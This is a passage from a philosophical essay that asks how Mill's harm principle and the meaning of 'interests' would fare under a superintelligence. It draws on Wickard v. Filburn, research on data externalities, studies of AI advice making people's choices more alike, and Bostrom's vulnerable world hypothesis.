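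A government in 1959 could not count how many people were drunk on a given night, so it might have defended a cruder law as the only one it could enforce. A superintelligence could count them, so it would not have that excuse. Better measurement worked against the drinker under Stephen's test, but here it helps him, because the system could leave him alone whenever the number of people drunk was below the limit. However, his freedom would then depend on what everyone else was doing, and he would have to check the count before opening a bottle. To give people a freedom they could rely on, the system would have to promise each of them an allowance that was safe even if everyone used all of it. If it promised every adult seven nights in thirty and spread the nights evenly, at most about 233,000 people would be drunk at once, but the solitary drinker, who drinks every night, would have to cut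 down.

### Filburn's wheat and guns near schools

The U.S. Supreme Court faced a similar problem of adding up small effects in *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942). Roscoe Filburn kept cows and chickens on a small farm in Ohio. The government had allotted him 11.1 acres of wheat for 1941, and he sowed 23. At his normal yield of 20.1 bushels an acre, the extra land would produce about 239 bushels. He usually sold part of his crop, fed part to his animals, ground some into flour for his household and kept the rest for seed.

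Congress had set the quotas to prop up the price. Levy explains in *Wickard v. Filburn 317 U.S. 111 (1942)* that wheat sold for only forty cents a bushel on a glutted world market, while the American government fixed the price at $1.16. Each grower stood to gain if the others grew less, and the U.S. Supreme Court noted that 81 per cent of those voting in a growers' referendum had supported the quota.

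The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce between the states, and the Court held unanimously that this power covered even wheat that never left the farm. A farmer who grows his own wheat has less need to buy any. In the passage reprinted in Teaching American History's *Wickard v. Filburn*, the Court accepted that Filburn's effect on demand might be "trivial by itself", but found it far from trivial when added to that of "many others similarly situated". It also held that a substantial economic effect was enough, whether earlier judges would have called it "direct" or "indirect". That rule leaves no room for Mill's distinction between conduct that affects others "directly, and in the first instance" and conduct that affects them only indirectly.

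The case was about which government could regulate farming, not whether Filburn had a right to be left alone, so it doesn't settle any question about liberty. Its arithmetic also differs from Devlin's. Every bushel Filburn grew for himself could replace one he would have bought, so he had a tiny but real effect on the market. Below the threshold, an extra drinker has no effect on the hospitals, and the effects of 100,000 such drinkers still add up to zero.

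Any such sum depends on who counts as "similarly situated". The Court grouped Filburn with other farmers who grew wheat for their own use. If it had grouped him with everyone who makes at home what they might have bought, Congress could also regulate people who darn their own socks. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against such regulation, complains in *Wickard v. Filburn (1942)* that the ruling left no limit on Congress's power to micromanage economic life.

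The Court did find a limit in *United States v. Lopez* (1995), when it struck down a federal law banning guns near schools. According to Teaching American History, this was the first time in more than fifty years that the Court had struck down a major federal law on these grounds. The government argued that guns in schools lead to violent crime and worse education, and that both eventually harm the national economy. The Court rejected this chain of inferences because the same reasoning would let Congress regulate anything. Mill had similarly objected that the temperance campaigner's "social rights" would justify any violation of liberty.

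A superintelligence might be able to prove every link in a chain like the government's. That would answer the complaint that the links were speculative, but not the complaint that a similar chain connects every other activity to the economy. Better measurement also wouldn't settle which people to count together. The superintelligence could group the solitary drinker with others who get drunk at home and find too few of them to matter, or it could group him with everyone unable to help in an emergency at midnight, including people who are asleep, and find that they are most of the population.

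## How a superintelligence could link each person's choices to everyone else's

Stephen and Devlin relied on links between people that were ordinary in their day, such as shared money, labour, habits and beliefs. A superintelligence that learned from everyone, advised everyone and ran most of the economy could add new ones. It could use one person's data to decide how to treat another, take its goals from everybody's values, and lead people to make similar choices by giving them similar advice. It could also put dangerous tools into private homes and become partly responsible for whatever it allowed. Some of these links already exist in a weak form, so there is evidence of their strength, but the others are conjecture.

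### What one person's data reveals about another

When the solitary drinker orders a bottle, the system learns something about him and about people who resemble him. Economists call this side effect a data externality. In the economic model in *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022), a person who shares data with an online platform also reveals information about everyone whose data are correlated with theirs.

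Suppose a platform wants to estimate one number about each of two people, a man and a woman, such as how much they drink. Before it has any data, its uncertainty about each person, measured as the average squared error of its best guess, is 1. The two numbers have a correlation of 0.8. If the man reveals his number exactly, the platform can use it to guess the woman's, which reduces its uncertainty about her to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so she loses almost two thirds of her privacy without revealing anything. In the paper's full model, people's data contain some noise, so the same correlation would leave an uncertainty of 0.68.

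His decision also makes withholding her data less valuable to her. If he had shared nothing, her data would have reduced the platform's uncertainty about her from 1 to 0. Now it would reduce it only from 0.36 to 0, so she might sell her data for about a third of the price she would otherwise have asked. Once she sells, he is in the same position, and both end up selling cheaply. Low prices for data therefore do not show that people care little about privacy. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that closing the data market can leave people better off in total, and that competition between platforms does not solve the problem. They suggest that an intermediary could transform each person's data to remove its correlation with other people's data before a platform receives it.

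Companies already use personal data to target advertising, and they can use it to charge customers different prices. Whether a superintelligence would know enough to tailor its treatment of everyone in this way is conjecture. If it did, the drinker's record might help it detect a stranger's secret drinking. It could then raise the stranger's insurance premium or catch her liver disease early, so the drinker's record could harm or help her.

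More data would not make each person's contribution larger. Suppose that any two people's numbers had a correlation of 0.8. The first person to share would cut the platform's uncertainty about a stranger who had shared nothing from 1 to 0.36, and the second would cut it to about 0.29. The hundredth would lower it by 0.00002. A system with billions of records would learn almost nothing about most strangers from one more drinker, unless he were unusual in a way that mattered, such as having a rare disease.

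The effect also comes from the system's record of the man's orders, not from the drinking itself. If the system kept no record, or never used it to make decisions about anyone else, his orders would reveal nothing about strangers.

### A target built from everyone's values

Under a proposal like coherent extrapolated volition, each person's values would be an input to a system that shaped everyone's future. A man who drinks every night for ten years may come to care less about his health or his work. That change in his values would slightly change the system's goals, which would affect people who have never met him.

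The size of the effect depends on how the system combines people's values. Suppose it averages N people's values on some scale, and the drinker's own value moves by one unit. The average moves by 1/N, which is one eight-billionth of a unit for eight billion people. If all eight billion live under the result, these changes add up to one unit, as much as the drinker's own value moved, but each is too small for a stranger to notice.

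If the system instead followed the majority on a question with two answers, his view would matter only when everyone else was evenly split, and he would then decide for the whole world. If eight billion others each tossed a fair coin to decide, the chance of a tie would be about one in 112,000. But if each had a 51 per cent chance of choosing the first answer, a tie would be so unlikely that he could safely ignore it.

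Extrapolation could shrink his influence further, because a drinker who wishes he were sober might supply much the same input as a sober man. And if the system read everybody's values only once, nothing he did to his character afterwards would change its target.

No existing AI takes its goals from everyone's values in this way. The nearest equivalents are language models, which learn from what a great many people have written. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the forecasting errors of three models with those of human forecasters across five subject areas, such as technology and geopolitics. The models' pattern of errors closely resembled that of human forecasts made before the release of ChatGPT (correlation 0.87). Spiro suggests that the models inherited human biases from their training data. Five subject areas are too few to establish this, but it is a plausible example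 of how habits of judgement shared by millions of people can enter a system, while one writer's quirks probably leave hardly any trace.

So the number of people who change matters here too. If a million people changed by one unit in the same direction, the average would move by 1/8,000 of a unit. They might all change in the same direction if they took advice from the same source.

### Advice from the same few systems

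*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than a billion people use language models each week. If the models give similar answers and people follow them, people who have never met will start to make similar choices.

This can cause trouble even if nobody's habits get worse on average. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula that explains why. Suppose N agents act partly at random, the random part of each one's behaviour has variance σ², and these parts have an average correlation of ρ. Then:

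Variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As the number of agents grows, the first term shrinks because independent deviations cancel out, while the second term stays the same.

In the earlier example, the hospitals and fire brigades serving a population of one million can cope with 250,000 drunk people. If each person has a 24 per cent chance of getting drunk on any night, the average is 240,000. If people decide independently, the nightly total will usually stay within a few hundred of that average and will practically never reach 250,000. But if shared advice creates a correlation of only 0.01 between any two people's decisions, the typical variation rises from about 430 people to about 43,000, and services will fail on roughly four nights in ten, even though people drink the same amount on average.

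One possible remedy is for each person's AI to decide at random whether tonight is a drinking night, but AI agents may be bad at making independent random choices. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) describes tests in which groups of four agents each had to choose an option with a probability of one third, without communicating. Shared inputs made their choices less independent, so ordinary dice would be safer.

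The best-known evidence that models give similar answers comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted the answers into numerical representations of their meaning and measured how similar these were, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river.

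Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that two answers to the same request will look similar partly because they are about the same subject. Even among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, between 20 and 32 per cent had similarity scores above 0.8. Some similarity remained after they allowed for the shared subject, and 80.5 per cent of the metaphors for time from the 15 models they sampled still used a river. But Jiang and colleagues did not measure how similar people's answers to the same requests would be, so the Jiang figures cannot show that models are less varied than people.

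Agreement on wrong answers is easier to interpret, because two models that are both right will agree anyway. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common. On 568 forecasting questions, Spiro found that the three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

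Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3 per cent if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of this gap may reflect real differences between applicants that any sensible employer would notice. But an applicant whom one model underrates is also more likely to be underrated by the others.

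Acting alike can also be useful. Ross and colleagues simulated a market and gradually substituted AI traders for traders who bought and sold at random. When the AI traders had accurate information, prices followed the asset's true value more closely. When the researchers fed all of them the same false commentary, the pricing error rose to between five and seven times its baseline. Shared advice could likewise help people, for example by persuading them to drink less during an ambulance strike, or hurt them if the advice were bad.

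Similar answers affect society only if people act on them, and the evidence for that is mixed. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, had an AI agent choose between pairs of Facebook pages that 1,000 users already followed. The agent slightly favoured popular pages, and giving it information about each user reduced this tendency by more than half. In a second study, 348 people chose films, books or podcasts, and agents chose for them from the same lists. Without information about a person, the agent picked titles that were far more popular than the person's own choices. Giving it that information led it to pick less popular titles, but also narrowed the range each person got. A superintelligence that knew everyone well might therefore make people less alike while keeping each person closer to their existing tastes.

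People may also keep the choices they care about. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, analysed 61,565 programs submitted to 285 online machine-learning contests since 2019. Programmers often have to choose an arbitrary starting number for a random process, and by May 2026 nearly 92 per cent of the submissions that set one used 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. Variable names and other details of the code also became more alike, but Burtch found no evidence that contestants' approaches to the problems did. Burtch attributes this to contestants leaving the details to the AI and deciding on the approach themselves.

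However, people do not always keep the important choices for themselves. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and gave about half of them access to an AI. Those who used it heavily were much more likely to take no side, though they chose how much to use it, so some may have had weaker opinions to begin with. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), people who saw an AI's answers to moral questions, along with its reasons, conformed to them about as much as other participants conformed to a human group. Among participants who faced the human group, more than half of the answers given aloud differed sharply from what the same people wrote on their own forms, compared with 2.6 per cent for the AI that gave reasons. People may have gone along with the group to fit in but believed the AI.

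Even when advice leads people to choose alike, one person's choice need not cause anyone else's. Suppose an AI recommends a drink to 100,000 people tonight and they all take one. If one of them had refused, the other 99,999 would still have drunk, because each was acting on the AI's advice. Anyone who wants to make people's choices less alike should therefore change that advice rather than stop a single drinker.

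### Dangerous tools at home

In 1859 a man behind closed curtains could hurt only a few people, perhaps by starting a fire, but technology could let one person at home hurt many more. Real nuclear bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had instead discovered how to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could not have kept such a simple method secret for long. Even in Bostrom's optimistic version of the story, extortionists, nihilists and people who were curious to see what would happen destroy many cities.

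Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is a general version of this worry. According to the hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what nearly everyone condemns, and cannot reliably solve global problems together. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of its economic output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

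Because the world is so large, even a tiny proportion of dangerous people could make such a disaster likely. If one person in a hundred million wants to cause one, there are 80 such people in a world of eight billion. If each has a one in twenty chance of succeeding in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 98 per cent. Devlin's drunkards harm society only when their small effects add up, but here one person could do all the damage, while nearly everyone else with the same tool would do none.

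AI already helps people with little training to write software and follow technical instructions, and some of this help could be useful for hacking or making weapons. But nobody working at home has come close to causing the damage Bostrom describes. How much damage AI could help an ordinary person do remains uncertain and depends partly on what developers allow their systems to do.

Bostrom argues that a general defence against such technologies would need constant surveillance of the whole world. A superintelligence that already ran the world, recording every bottle and controlling production, would come close to providing this, so the danger would be greatest before it had that control or wherever its control was incomplete. Bostrom also describes narrower defences. For instance, a few closely watched companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed a machine to make it.

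If the drinker kept a machine for making viruses in his kitchen, getting drunk beside it would be everyone's concern. The system could take away the machine and still let him drink. It might have to search his kitchen to find the machine, but it would not have to act on anything else it saw there.

### When permitting something becomes a choice

Suppose the drinker falls asleep and misses his sister's birthday dinner. A system that runs the deliveries could have held back the bottle, or woken him and sent a car. It did neither, so it allowed a disappointment that it could easily have prevented.

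Mill accepted that people can harm others by failing to act, but he thought society should hold them responsible for this only in exceptional cases. This makes sense for human beings, who can prevent very few of the harms around them. A system that could prevent almost any harm would have to choose whether to prevent each one, and any harm it allowed would be partly its own doing. Nothing has that much power today, but an online platform that knowingly leaves up an abusive post is in a similar position on a small scale.

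In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Yudkowsky asks how a very powerful AI could help people without taking over their lives. He imagines an AI that makes sure you get at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750, so it gives you $250. You could say that you earned nearly all the money yourself, or that your work made no difference, because the AI would have given you the full million if you had done nothing.

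On the second view, the AI could have given you far more help and also left you with more control. If it had given you $1,000,000 whatever you did, and you had then earned $999,750, each dollar you earned would have left you a dollar richer. The AI reduces your control through its policy of topping up the result to a figure it has chosen. Yudkowsky thought that people could reasonably want not to be "optimized too hard" in this way.

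The same difference could arise with the drinker's health. A system that had chosen a level of health for him could let him drink and then repair his liver each morning by exactly enough to keep him at that level, so his choice to drink would no longer affect how healthy he was. If the system instead gave everyone the same good medical care, his health would still depend partly on what he drank.

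Yudkowsky's tentative solution was a world with better rules that are stable and simple enough for people to understand and use, but "free of meddling gods beyond that". He compared the rules to gravity, which people can work with because it does not adjust to their individual needs. One reader of the essay asked whether the AI would still determine what people did, since it could predict the results so much better than they could. Another suspected that rules good enough to want would be too complicated for people to follow, leaving them still living under an alien mind. A third proposed a test that compares the change in the final outcome to the change in the person's own actions. The AI that hands over $250 fails this test, because the outcome is $1,000,000 however hard the person works.

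Stable rules would give people more control over their lives, but the system would still be responsible, because it could have made different rules. Believers in a good and all-powerful god face the same difficulty in explaining why that god permits suffering. Yudkowsky described *Fun Theory*, the series of essays that includes *Free to Optimize*, as part of an answer to that problem. One familiar defence is that people need a world in which their choices have real consequences, though this justifies a missed birthday dinner more convincingly than the death of a child.

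Being responsible for what it permits does not automatically give the system a reason to forbid more. If it lets the man drink, it is partly responsible for his sister's disappointment, but if it withholds the bottle, it is fully responsible for overruling him. Since it is responsible either way, its responsibility is not a reason to choose one policy over the other.

### How much one choice can change

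A superintelligence can increase one person's effect on others by learning from people's records, pooling their values or giving them dangerous tools, but by very different amounts. A person with a dangerous enough tool could kill millions, while one record among billions, or a one-in-eight-billion share of the pooled values, changes almost nothing for any particular stranger. Shared advice mainly leads people to make similar choices, which matters most when harm depends on how many people do the same thing at once. The power to prevent harm makes the AI share responsibility for the effect of the man's drinking on his sister, but doesn't add to that effect.

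In such a world, every choice would probably depend on everyone else's in the weak sense that some path of cause and effect connects any two people, but Stephen thought the same of London in 1873. The new links change the argument only if they are strong enough to matter, and a link that looks strong may have little effect.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people decide how much to donate after talking to an AI, talking to another person or getting no advice. Participants rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but the donations were no different. Spiro looked at 179 questions on a forecasting website that were open before and after ChatGPT's release. Human forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, but no more than Spiro would expect if both were moving towards the truth.

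These results are weak evidence about a superintelligence. Spiro's test had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and its participants were skilled forecasters, who may be unusually hard to influence. A much more capable adviser might also be much more persuasive. But the results show that advice can be popular and similar without always producing similar behaviour.

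The system has already seen thousands of the man's orders, so one bottle on one night adds almost nothing to what it can infer about strangers. One evening hardly alters his values, which are a tiny part of everyone's combined values. He ignored the system's advice, so he is not acting in unison with the people who follow it, and he has no dangerous machine in his kitchen. The largest effect on anyone else is probably still his sister's worry, which would have been just as real in 1859, when Mill published *On Liberty*.

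## The first reply: damage to interests is not the same as any effect

Mill could grant that the drinker's evening affects his sister and still deny that this gives society a say. In chapter IV of *On Liberty*, society gains authority over conduct that "affects prejudicially the interests of others", and only then may anyone ask whether interfering would do good. A man who paints his front door orange affects everyone who walks past it, but this doesn't give them a say in the colour. If he pours the leftover paint into his neighbours' well, he damages something they need, so society may consider whether to interfere.

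The reply works only if "interest" can be defined, and Mill never defined it. His readers have proposed several definitions, which differ a good deal in how much of the drinker's life they leave under his own control.

### Interests that depend on recognized standards

The political theorist J. C. Rees started the modern debate with a 1960 article. He argued that whether one person's conduct affects another is a question of fact, while whether it affects her interests is partly a judgment about what matters. A very sensitive person may be affected by almost anything, but she does not have more interests than other people. Rees held that interests differ from whims because they "depend for their existence on social recognition".

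In the England of 1859, people accepted that a sister could expect her brother to repay a loan, but probably not that she could expect him to stay sober in his own house. His drinking makes her miserable, but on Rees's account it does not damage her interests. If he moved to a town where nearly everyone was teetotal and believed that families were entitled to sober neighbours, the same drinking at home would damage an interest. John Gray (1979), in *Mill*, gives the similar example of a puritan who claims an interest in the moral environment where his children grow up.

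The philosopher Richard Wollheim objected that Rees had made Mill's principle conservative and relativistic. On Rees's reading, liberty could grow only after prevailing standards had changed in its favour, and the same act could be free in one society and punishable in another. Mill wrote *On Liberty* because he feared prevailing opinion, so he is unlikely to have wanted that opinion to set the limits of liberty.

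Rees's distinction can hold without this feature. Ben Saunders, in *Reformulating Mill’s Harm Principle*, accepts that not every effect touches a person's interests but sees no reason to assume that interests need social recognition. Dale Miller, in *The Place of “The Liberty of Thought and Discussion” in On Liberty*, takes interests to be things especially useful to people whatever their aims in life. He thinks Mill would have included life, liberty, health, possessions, security and probably some privacy. He also thinks Mill would have kept the list short, because each added interest makes more effects count as harms.

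The drinker takes none of these things from his neighbours. His sister's case is less certain, because worry can make people ill. Ten, in his chapter on The Victorian Web, discusses a strict Sabbatarian who becomes physically ill at the thought of Sunday entertainments. We could blame the illness on his unusual sensitivity, but the entertainments still help to cause it. Ten suggests that it may be easier to shield such a person, or to help him face the knowledge calmly, than to stop everyone else. A superintelligence could likewise treat the sister's anxiety without stopping her brother from drinking.

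### Utility as the standard

Ted Honderich wanted a standard that would not change with public opinion. On his account, self-regarding acts are those that do not violate what *ought* to be the interests of others, and the principle of utility determines what those interests are. To establish an interest in sober neighbours, a teetotal town would have to show that people would be happier overall if they could demand sobriety from one another, not just that its residents believed they had such an interest.

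This makes the principle circular. To find out whether the drinker damages his sister's interests, we would have to ask whether general happiness would increase if she could require him to stay sober. Mill wanted society to ask that question only after it had found some damage. Ten credits Honderich with exploring the difficulty candidly, and thinks that on this account Mill might as well have applied utility directly.

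The problem is less serious if we consult utility only once, when we draw up the list of interests, just as the hospital considered the effects of presents only when it made its rule. But the list could change whenever our calculations of utility changed.

In *Mill on liberty*, Honderich (1967) offered an alternative to the readings of Rees and Wollheim but still found Mill's principle "seriously flawed". In the New Statesman, Honderich (2007) complained that Mill had no adequate definition of harm. He thought a more clear-headed Mill would have had to consider that by harm he meant whatever the conventions of 1859 called harm, and that Mill could not have accepted this.

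### Giving dislike no weight

Ten doubts that Mill meant to separate interests from effects, because Mill switches freely between the two words and even allows that society may have an "indirect interest" in private conduct. Ten thinks the important distinction is between direct and indirect effects, and that indirect effects include the dislike and disapproval that Mill refused to count as reasons. If the other reasons for closing a bar are too weak, adding the neighbours' disgust still cannot justify closing it.

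On this reading, Mill allows society to interfere in any area of life, but only for the right kind of reason. Ten points out that Mill's case would therefore survive even if every private act affected other people in some further way. Devlin could not find a private area that the law could never enter, but Mill's argument does not require one.

The disgust of the drinker's neighbours therefore does not count. His sister's distress is again a harder case, because it may come from fear that he will ruin his liver rather than from dislike or disapproval of his drinking. Mill acknowledged that the harm people do to themselves may affect those close to them "through their sympathies", but he still left the conduct free unless it broke an obligation. A good reason to agree with him is that her distress is about the drinker's own good, which Mill says is not a sufficient ground for compelling him.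 If her concern for his good could justify what his good cannot, a man with a devoted sister would have less freedom than a man without one.

A utilitarian will find it hard to follow Mill here, because utilitarians count pain whatever its source. Wollheim tried to resolve this by arguing that utilitarians must calculate as if nobody yet held any moral views. Otherwise an act could become wrong merely because enough people felt strongly that it was. Ten replies that whether an act is wrong and whether to ban it are separate questions. By the time a legislature considers a ban, people are already distressed, and a utilitarian has to count that distress. Ten concludes that Mill's defence of liberty is not wholly utilitarian. If he is right, an AI designed only to maximize happiness would not respect Mill's distinction unless its designers added it.

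### Wrongful setbacks

Feinberg, in *Harm to Others* (1984), held that for the purposes of the harm principle, one person harms another only by both setting back her interests and wronging her. A shopkeeper who loses customers to a better shop suffers a setback, but nobody has wronged him. A taxi driver who fails to turn up wrongs his passenger, but he has not left her worse off if the flight she misses crashes. On this definition the drinker does not harm his sister, because she has no right to his sobriety, even if her worry sets back her interests.

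We need to know what rights people have before we can use the definition to judge who has suffered harm. Tahzib discusses Joseph Raz's view that the harm principle therefore cannot help us work out what those rights are. If an AI gave every member of a health scheme a right to have the other members keep costs down, the drinker could wrong millions of people without changing his habits.

Saunders argues in *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* that Mill did not limit harm to violations of rights. Mill uses the competitive examination as an example of harm that does not justify interference. The example works only if losing is a harm, even though the losers had no right to win.

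### Harm as any bad consequence

Piers Norris Turner goes furthest in the other direction. According to Miller, he holds that Mill counts any negative consequence as a harm, even a busybody's displeasure. The neighbours' disgust and the sister's worry would then both be harms. They would not be enough to justify stopping the drinker, but society could consider it and weigh the burden of doing so. In 1859 the burden of policing private drinking would probably have been too great, as it was under Stephen's test.

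Piers Norris Turner (2020), in *The Arguments of On Liberty*, notes that Mill's principle seems able to secure a liberal society by itself only if we narrow the meaning of harm in a way Mill "never specifies". That is fair, but Mill does give some guidance. Ten observes in The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* that Mill wants us to be free to do what does not harm others "even though they should think our conduct foolish, perverse, or wrong". If disapproval were itself a harm, we would lose that freedom whenever anyone disapproved.

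Turner's version still includes one absolute rule, that society may not coerce a man for his own good. Turner thinks Mill based this rule on the belief that ordinary adults know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. In Turner's view, Mill could give up this belief in the light of modern psychology and keep his argument that people and societies develop through discussion and experiment. But that argument supports only a general presumption against interference. A system that had studied the drinker for years might judge his good better than he does, and the absolute rule would then lose its basis.

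The utilitarian R. M. Hare defined harm even more broadly, as frustrating a person's desires. Ten objects that a Jew going about his daily business would then harm any fanatical Nazi who wants him dead. Hare accepted that such a desire ought to prevail if it outweighed the desires of all the victims, though he thought this would never happen in real life.

Hare counted desires as well as feelings, so on his view someone could be harmed without ever finding out. Drawing the curtains would not stop the drinker from harming a stranger who wanted nobody to drink alone. An AI that aimed to satisfy people's idealized wishes could reason the same way and count his private drinking as a harm.

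### Harm the drinker could prevent

Society might also want to interfere with the drinker because of harm he could prevent. Mark Tunick argues that Mill allowed interference only with the immediate cause of a harm. Saunders disagrees, citing the evidence Mill gave in 1870 on the Contagious Diseases Acts, which restricted prostitutes to limit the spread of disease. Mill objected to singling out the women, since it was their clients who infected innocent people. But he said that if the state examined anyone, it should examine both, or else the men rather than the women. So he did not rule out examining the women, even though they were not the immediate cause. Saunders accepts that this does not settle whether Mill would interfere with people who played no part in causing the harm.

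If he would, then a drinker who has damaged nobody's interests is still not fully protected. Suppose the ambulance service is short of a driver tonight. Society could require him to stay sober and drive, and a superintelligence might find him a similar task every night. But Ten notes that in Mill's own examples of preventing harm, the harm is serious and the burden on the person compelled is slight. Ten adds that this sort of compulsion interrupts an activity without prohibiting it. An angler may have to put down his rod to save a drowning man, but the emergency does not justify banning fishing. Requiring the drinker to be on duty every night would amount to a ban on drinking. A superintelligence would also seldom need him, because it could send a self-driving ambulance.

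Saunders would stop relying on the idea of self-regarding conduct altogether. He thinks Mill should have said that society may interfere only to prevent harm that the person harmed has not consented to. Even if no act were purely self-regarding, people would still be free to do many things because everyone harmed had consented. The drinker knows what drink is doing to his liver and accepts it. He needs other people's consent only if he harms them, not whenever he affects them, so whether he needs it still depends on what counts as harm.

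### What more connection would change

Suppose the system traces the effects of one bottle to a billion strangers. On Miller's reading, these effects give society no reason to act, however many people they reach, unless they damage somebody's life, health, possessions or other interests.

The wide readings give a different result. Imagine that the system publishes its records and a billion people each feel a minute's irritation at the man's drinking, about 1,900 years in total. On Turner's reading, society could weigh all of that irritation against the man's enjoyment of his evening, and he might well lose. On Ten's reading, the irritation would count for nothing, however much there is, because he excludes it as a kind of reason.

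Connection can also damage interests that any sensible list would include. Suppose that treating the drinker's liver costs £100,000 and eight billion people share the bill equally. Each of them loses about a thousandth of a penny. Saunders mentions that we might count only significant effects, which would exclude a loss this small. But if a hundred million people needed the same treatment, each person's share would be £1,250. This is Devlin's argument from numbers again. It could justify charging drinkers for their treatment, but not stopping a drinker who had paid.

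Many of the new effects would reach strangers only because the AI system had decided, for example, to raise a woman's insurance premium after studying the drinker's record. Miller explains that, for Mill, a person who influences another to do harm has not generally done harm himself, provided that person could still deliberate and decide. If the AI can weigh the evidence and choose, the woman's complaint is against the AI. Mill made an exception for a speaker who inflames a mob outside a corn dealer's house because, on Miller's reading, the crowd is too agitated to think clearly. A formula that raises premiums automatically does not deliberate either, but the drinker is not trying to trigger it, and whoever wrote it could change it.

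### Who decides what counts as an interest

On the narrow readings, the drinker is protected only while the list of interests stays short. Suppose an AI bases the list on idealized values, and concludes that people who knew more and reasoned better would want clear-headed neighbours and would think everyone entitled to them. The drinker would then damage the interests of all his neighbours without changing his habits. Wollheim's complaint against Rees applies again, with the AI in place of the majority, and the circularity in Honderich's account recurs. Idealized values would determine the size of the protected sphere, which people wanted in order to keep those values from overriding their choices.

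The AI's standards might be much better than the majority's, but Mill did not object only to bad standards. Ten (1980), in *Mill on Liberty*, explains that Mill also criticized enlightened people who asked what society ought to like without challenging the idea that one group could impose its tastes, "however cultivated", on everyone else. Mill was thinking of human reformers, but an AI that enforced what people ought to want would be doing the same thing. It could also be harder to live with than a majority. The drinker can argue with his neighbours or move to another town. A system that runs the world may already have predicted and discounted his arguments, and he cannot move away from it.

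The best answer is to define interests as a list of what people need whatever they value, as Miller does, and to add nothing to it based on anyone's view of a good life. A monk, a drinker and a temperance campaigner disagree about how to live, but all need to be alive, unhurt and secure. Ten's rule about reasons would help keep the list short. If disapproval gives no reason to interfere, neither does the disapproval people would feel if they were better informed. People would have to settle the list and the rule before the system took charge, and the system could not be allowed to revise either based on its own conclusions.

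Some philosophers reject the harm principle because nobody has produced a satisfactory definition of harm. Folland (2022) answers that the principle can be plausible without a complete and problem-free account of harm. We know that poisoning a well harms people and painting a door orange does not, even if we cannot classify everything in between.

A superintelligence might still weaken the basis of the list. Ten ties much of Mill's idea of harm to the rules about violence, property and promises that Hart thought no society could do without. Hart based these rules on the simple facts that people can injure one another, are roughly equal in power, have limited altruism and need scarce resources. A superintelligence would be more powerful than any person and might make many things plentiful. But people would still be easy to injure, so the rules against violence would still be needed.

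Property would be less secure. Ten notes that a society needs some property rules but could survive with many different sets, and he thinks Mill would choose between them by their utility. An AI choosing the rules could give everyone a share in everyone else's future labour, and a man who drank himself into poor health would then be damaging other people's property. To prevent this, the list would have to include each person's control over their own body and time.

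People would still have to choose the list, so part of Wollheim's complaint remains. A majority might choose badly, or leave out something that a minority needs. But once the majority had accepted the list and the rule about reasons, it could not use its own disgust as a reason to stop the drinker. His freedom would depend on other people's opinions only when they chose the list.

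## When forecasting turns contingent injury into definite risk

A stranger's survival belongs on any list of interests, and almost anything a person does might slightly change a stranger's chance of dying. Mill argued in *On Liberty* that society may act on a definite risk of damage but should put up with merely contingent injury. An injury is merely contingent if the conduct breaks no specific duty and causes no "perceptible hurt to any assignable individual" except the person acting.

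Whether a hurt is perceptible, and whether anyone can say who suffered it, depends partly on what people know. In August 1854 a mother in Broad Street, London, washed her sick baby's nappies and emptied the water into a cesspool in front of the house. The cesspool leaked into the well of a public pump, and about 600 people died of cholera. Most doctors blamed cholera on bad air, so her neighbours would have thought the washing was her own business. After the physician John Snow and a local curate traced the outbreak to the pump and the cesspool, anyone could see that emptying such water there endangered the whole street, as it had before they found the cause.

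A superintelligence could trace much fainter connections between conduct and harm than the one Snow traced to the Broad Street pump. How far this would shrink the protected sphere depends on what Mill meant by "definite". The word could mean that someone can specify the risk exactly, or that the risk is large enough to matter. Mill's example of a policeman drunk on duty does not settle the question, because the risk he creates is definite in both senses. If exactness were enough, every improvement in forecasting would take away some liberty. If the risk must also be substantial, better forecasting would restrict liberty only where it revealed a danger that was already serious, as the one in Broad Street was.

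The second reading suits Mill better. In his last chapter he warns that almost any legitimate freedom could fairly be described as making some crime easier, and he takes this as a reason to distrust preventive laws. Forecasting can also return conduct to the sphere Mill protects from interference. He would put a special restriction on a man convicted of violence while drunk, but if a system could predict with certainty that he would fall asleep peacefully tonight, the reason for restricting him tonight would be gone.

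### The paralysis argument

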